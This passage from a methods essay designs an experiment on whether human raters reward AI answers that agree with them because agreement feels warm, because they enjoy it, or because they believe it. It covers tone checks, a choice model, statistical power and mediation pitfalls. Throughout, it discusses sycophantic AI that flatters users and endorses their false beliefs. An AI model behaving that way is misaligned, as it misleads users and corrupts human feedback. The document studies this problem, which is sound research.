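The design needs false answers as well as true ones. If every answer is true, only raters who are right see an answer that agrees with them, so comparing agreement with disagreement also means comparing right raters with wrong ones. When Wu and colleagues tested factual claims, they chose not to vary the AI's accuracy, and its response supported the participant's initial view in 63.3% of trials. Researchers can't assign beliefs at random, but with 40 claims nearly every rater will be right about some and wrong about others, so they can compare the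 same rater's ratings across claims.

In the first part of the session, raters see two answers at a time and choose the one they would rather receive. Later, for different claims, they see one answer at a time and rate it from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- how friendly the wording is
- how kind the answer feels
- how accurate it is
- how far it agrees with them
- how clearly it is written

The question about agreement should be worded neutrally. Yu and Rau's questionnaire includes a suitable item, that the response "aligned with my point of view". Its item about the assistant "just telling me what I wanted to hear" is less suitable because it implies a motive.

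Raters choose between answers and rate them in separate parts of the study because one question can influence the response to the other. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform, and said which seemed more human-written and which they would endorse. Answers that the AI wrote directly seemed less human in 93.3% of comparisons but received 60.4% of the preferences. So people can prefer an answer without thinking it has every good quality. However, these annotators answered both questions in one interface, which the paper acknowledges may have primed them.

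### What each explanation predicts

For half of the claims, raters also read a convincing account of the truth before seeing any answers. The table shows what the four explanations predict when both answers have the same tone. "Agreement" means agreement with the view the rater originally gave.

| Why raters choose agreeing answers | Does agreement raise perceived warmth? | Does agreement win choices? | Effect on choices once raters know the truth |
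|---|---|---|---|
| They like a warm tone | No | No | None |
| They mistake agreement for warmth | Yes | Yes | Some may remain |
| They enjoy agreement | No | Yes | Some may remain |
| They believe the agreeing answer | No | Yes | Disappears |

The decisive test is whether raters find an answer warmer when it agrees with them and the tone stays the same. Suppose people who believe a number can be due find the warm "not due" answer colder than the warm "due" answer, and people who don't believe this find it warmer. A difference in wording can't explain both results, because both groups read the same answers.

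Each row describes a pure case, and a real rater may fit several. The accuracy ratings show whether the explanation of the truth convinced people. They can't distinguish between the cases, because anyone who believes a claim will rate an answer that supports it as more accurate, whatever drives their choices. The clarity ratings are meant to detect a general good impression, which would raise them as much as the warmth ratings.

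Raters might reasonably treat agreement as evidence of goodwill. To address this objection, researchers can tell raters that the position each answer takes was chosen at random, and rely mainly on ratings of how friendly the wording is.

### Writing the answers

Tone and position should always be in separate sentences. Researchers can write the position sentences first, with one reason for each side, and then add a warm or neutral opening without changing those sentences. Yazan and colleagues did something similar in *The Decision to Verify*. They had their warm chatbot rewrite neutral answers, then edited the results to begin with "Amazing question!" and end with an offer to explore the topic further. But the chatbot also added emotional words and emojis to the part that answered the question, which copying that part word for word from the neutral answer would have prevented.

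A good test of an opening is whether it fits equally well before either position. "You're right" and "Exactly!" fail this test, as does the stock phrase in Sun and Wang's instructions for a complimentary manner. "I see your point" also fails, because readers expect a "but" to follow. "Ten years without a win must be frustrating" passes, because it expresses sympathy for a feeling that a player on either side could have.

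The position sentences should state the claim without referring to the user's opinion. "Your numbers are not due" can go to any player, but "I don't think that's right" only fits a player who believes the numbers are due. Words like "however" and "actually" cause the same problem because they also signal disagreement.

The warm and neutral openings should be about equal in length and formality. Sun and Wang concede that their neutral assistant may also have been more formal, so raters who preferred the complimentary one may just have liked its casual language.

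Some differences will remain, because "not due" contains a negative and may sound a little colder than "due". This doesn't bias the estimate of agreement if raters on both sides read both answers and count equally, but it could make true answers look unappealing if they were always negative. Researchers can avoid that by choosing claims so that the true answer is negative half of the time.

If a language model drafts the answers, people should check them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had test messages written to pressure an assistant, each through one tactic, such as flattery or hostility. When two other models examined 210 of the messages, both detected the intended tactic in 75.7% of them, but both identified it as the main tactic in only 23.3%.

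### Checking the tone with raters from both sides

Before the main study, a separate group should rate the warmth of the answers to check that those taking either position are equally friendly. But if agreement affects perceived warmth, it will also affect these ratings.

Suppose that in the check, people who believe in due numbers rate the warm "due" answer 0.9 points warmer than the warm "not due" answer, while people who don't believe in them rate it 0.3 points colder. Let g be the real difference in the friendliness of the wording, and h the effect of agreement on perceived warmth. Then

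g + h = 0.9

g − h = −0.3

so g is 0.3 and h is 0.6. The "due" answer really is slightly friendlier, but agreement has twice as large an effect.

If 80% of the group believed in due numbers and the researchers averaged everyone's ratings together, the "due" answer would appear 0.66 points warmer than the "not due" answer. Rewriting the "not due" answer to close that gap would make it 0.36 points too warm and hide much of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. They should instead average the ratings of believers and nonbelievers separately and give the two averages equal weight. This method assumes that agreement affects both sides' ratings equally, so a third group should also rate the openings with no position attached.

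Readers' impressions can change even when the wording doesn't. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said whether they wanted to talk to an AI or a human, and some got the partner they hadn't chosen. Their ratings of the AI's empathy depended on whether they had chosen it, but a language model that coded the conversations found no significant difference in how much empathy the AI expressed. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring an explanation to the reader's circumstances made it seem warmer (p = 0.008) even when its tone was neutral. Automated scoring doesn't rely on readers' opinions, but Rehani and colleagues' results suggest that it can also mix tone with agreement.

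Researchers also need to check that raters noticed the disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people discussed politics with a chatbot and then said whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most got this right, but the chatbot's stance was less clear to them when it disagreed, and the paper suggests that its respectful tone may have been the reason. The main findings held among participants who had clearly identified the stance.

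However, it is risky for the main analysis to exclude everyone who misread an answer. If warm wording causes people to miss the disagreement, this exclusion will remove the people most affected by the warmth from the warm, disagreeing condition. It is safer to report the results with and without them, and to ask "What does this answer say about the numbers?" instead of "Does it agree with you?"

### The model of the choices

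For each answer, let W be +½ if its tone is warm and −½ if neutral, A be +½ if it agrees with the rater and −½ if it disagrees, and T be +½ if it is true and −½ if false. Its score is

score = w·W + a·A + t·T + c·W·A + d·W·T + e·W·A·T

and the log-odds that a rater chooses one answer over another is the difference between their scores. As before, *a* and *t* are the effects of agreement and truth, now averaged over both tones, and *w* is the effect of a warm tone. The other terms are interactions. The value of *c* shows how much more agreement matters in warm answers than in neutral ones, *d* does the same for truth, and *e* allows tone to matter more to raters who are right than to raters who are wrong.

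The formula has no A·T term because it would cancel out. That product depends only on whether the rater is right, which is the same for both answers in a pair. Researchers therefore can't tell from the choices whether agreement itself matters more to people who are right. Since people might hold true beliefs more firmly, researchers can compare right and wrong raters who were equally confident in the first session.

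The analysis should include interactions between tone, agreement and correctness. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports regressions that include the interaction between sycophancy and a human-like style. If the regressions coded each feature as 0 or 1, as is usual, sycophancy raised people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.76 points with the plainer style but by only 0.22 with the human-like one. Sun and Wang's finding that praise and agreement together arouse suspicion follows the same pattern.

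Interactions require far more data than main effects. Detecting an agreement effect of 0.24, which corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons, with 80% probability takes about 545 choices between answers with the same tone. An interaction of the same size takes about 2,200 choices, and one half as large takes about 8,700, or 435 raters making 20 choices each. These figures treat every choice as independent, so the real requirements are higher. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 648 trials, and participants changed their minds after a confirmation in only four. Their estimate is compatible with the voice cutting the effect of contradiction on changed diagnoses to about a third or multiplying it by 39, so their failure to find an interaction is weak evidence that none exists.

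### Random effects for raters and questions

A study that used only the lottery claim could not separate the effect of agreement from the effect of something peculiar to lotteries. The remedy is to use several examples of each type of material, which Wells and Windschitl (1999) call stimulus sampling. The analysis must then treat the 40 claims as a sample of all the claims the researchers could have used, just as it treats the raters as a sample of people.

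Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, show how mixed models can account for variation among both participants and stimuli. Here, such a model would estimate the average effect of agreement and how much that effect varies from rater to rater and from claim to claim. Judd and colleagues found substantial biases in analyses that ignored either kind of variation.

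Suppose, for illustration, that agreement has no effect on average, but its effect varies across claims with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-odds. A study with ten claims would then typically misestimate the average effect by about 0.6/√10 = 0.19, however many raters it had. With 40 claims, the typical error would fall to 0.09. If the analysis ignored the variation between claims, adding raters would narrow the confidence interval around a chance result. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that the rate of false positives in such analyses can approach 100%.

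Variation between items can be almost as large as variation between people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants responded to an AI's verdicts on whether statements were truthful or deceptive. The variance between statements was 35.9, and the variance between participants was 39.4. Both were small compared with the remaining variance of 501, but averaging over hundreds of participants does not reduce the variance between statements.

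Röthlingshöfer and colleagues allowed for overall differences between participants and between their twelve cases, but not for differences in the effect of contradiction across participants or cases. The study proposed here should also allow the effects of tone, agreement and truth, and their interactions, to vary, since every rater sees each condition several times.

### How much disagreement a warm tone offsets

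Suppose the study finds that a warm tone adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds of winning, agreement adds 0.8 and correctness adds 0.4, with no interactions. A warm tone would then offset about 63% (0.5/0.8) of the log-odds an answer loses by disagreeing.

This ratio is less certain than either estimate in it. If the estimates were independent and each had a standard error of 0.1, the ratio's 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to 91%, so the researchers could conclude that warmth makes up for some of the disagreement but couldn't say how much.

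For a rater who is wrong, the disagreeing answer also has truth on its side. Here is how often it would win:

| Disagreeing answer | Agreeing answer | Rater is wrong | Rater is right |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | Neutral | 40% | 23% |
| Warm | Neutral | 52% | 33% |
| Warm | Warm | 40% | 23% |

A friendly opening would raise the correction's share of raters' choices from 40% to 52% against a neutral answer that endorses the mistake. If the endorsement were friendly too, the correction's share would return to 40%. Making every answer warmer would therefore not change how often raters reward false agreement. When the rater is right, a friendly opening would also raise a false answer's share from 23% to 33% against a neutral, correct one.

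### Why a mediation analysis doesn't settle the cause

If agreement raises both perceived warmth and an answer's chance of winning, that alone doesn't show that raters choose the answer because it seems warmer. Researchers usually test this explanation with a mediation analysis. They first estimate the effect of agreement on how much raters like an answer, then add perceived warmth to the model. If the effect shrinks, they attribute the reduction to warmth.

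That analysis can find mediation where there is none. Suppose agreement raises raters' pleasure by one point, and pleasure also varies between raters for other reasons, with a standard deviation of one point. Liking equals pleasure, and the warmth rating equals pleasure plus random error, also with a standard deviation of one point. Perceived warmth therefore has no influence on liking. But among answers that agree equally with the rater, liking is half a point higher on average for each extra point of rated warmth, because both reflect pleasure. The analysis would then attribute half of the effect of agreement to perceived warmth.

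Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the researchers randomly assigned agreement but not the warmth ratings. In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) warn that mediation analyses of nonexperimental data are likely to be biased, and that even experiments can't remove every threat to such analyses. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* describes a later framework that makes the necessary assumptions explicit. These are still strong and untestable, but researchers can calculate how badly they would have to fail before the conclusion changed.

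The proposed study allows a somewhat better estimate because it assigns tone at random. Suppose a warm tone raises perceived warmth by 1.2 points and the log-odds of winning by 0.5. Each point of perceived warmth would then add about 0.42 to the log-odds. If agreement raises perceived warmth by 0.6 points, that added warmth would account for 0.25 of agreement's total effect of 0.8, or roughly three tenths.

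This calculation assumes that a warm tone affects choices only by making the answer seem warmer. It also assumes that an extra point of perceived warmth affects choices equally whether it comes from agreement or from a friendly opening. The second assumption is doubtful if people discount praise as flattery but take agreement as sincere.

Researchers could also try to reduce the confusion directly, by teaching a random half of the raters to judge warmth by wording alone and checking whether agreement then influences their choices less than it influences the other raters'. If so, this would be stronger evidence than any mediation analysis that raters mistake agreement for warmth, though the lesson might also make them more careful about the facts.

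None of this affects the decisive test, which is whether agreement raises perceived warmth. The researchers control agreement, so they can measure its effect with an ordinary comparison of ratings.

### Limits of the design

The rules that separate tone from position also make the answers less natural. An answer that never mentions the lottery player's view can't engage with his reasoning, and doing so may be the kindest way to disagree with him. The study would therefore show how far a friendly opening makes up for disagreement, and could easily underestimate how far a thoughtful reply can.

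Raters would also see disagreement more often than they do in ordinary use. On one of Naveed and Fain's tests, the baseline assistant agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time. People used to that much agreement may at first find an assistant that contradicts them half the time unusually cold, then adjust. Researchers can check for this by comparing ratings from early and late trials.

Each exchange in the design is a single turn. In a longer conversation the player could argue back, and an assistant that kept agreeing might seem more caring or less sincere over time. Longer conversations would be more realistic, but the experimenter would lose control of the wording because the replies would have to respond to what each person wrote. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes a compromise. The instructions for its sycophantic, neutral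 and challenging assistants were identical on tone and formatting and differed only on how to respond to people's views. The assistants' tone could still differ, so someone would have to compare the transcripts.

Many conversations in which agreement matters most, such as those about a quarrel with a sister, concern moral questions without a correct answer. Researchers can include these questions by leaving correctness out of the model and varying only tone and agreement. For these questions, they could not tell whether raters prefer an answer because it agrees with them or because they sincerely believe it is right, since there would be no correct answer to give the raters. They could still test whether raters mistake agreement for kindness, because that test needs only people on both sides of a question who read the same answers.

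The hardest limit to remove is that paid raters differ from users. A paid rater who takes a side on 40 claims is a believing rater, but cares less about most of them than a user cares about his own problem. It isn't clear which way this difference would change the results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that as the stakes for the user rose from low to high, the preference for more agreeable answers grew from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points among Chatbot Arena's voters, but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers.

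Running the experiment inside a real assistant would reach people with a stake in the answers, but half of those answers would be false. Researchers would have to correct every false answer afterwards and limit the study to harmless subjects, which would exclude the medical and financial questions where false agreement does the most damage.
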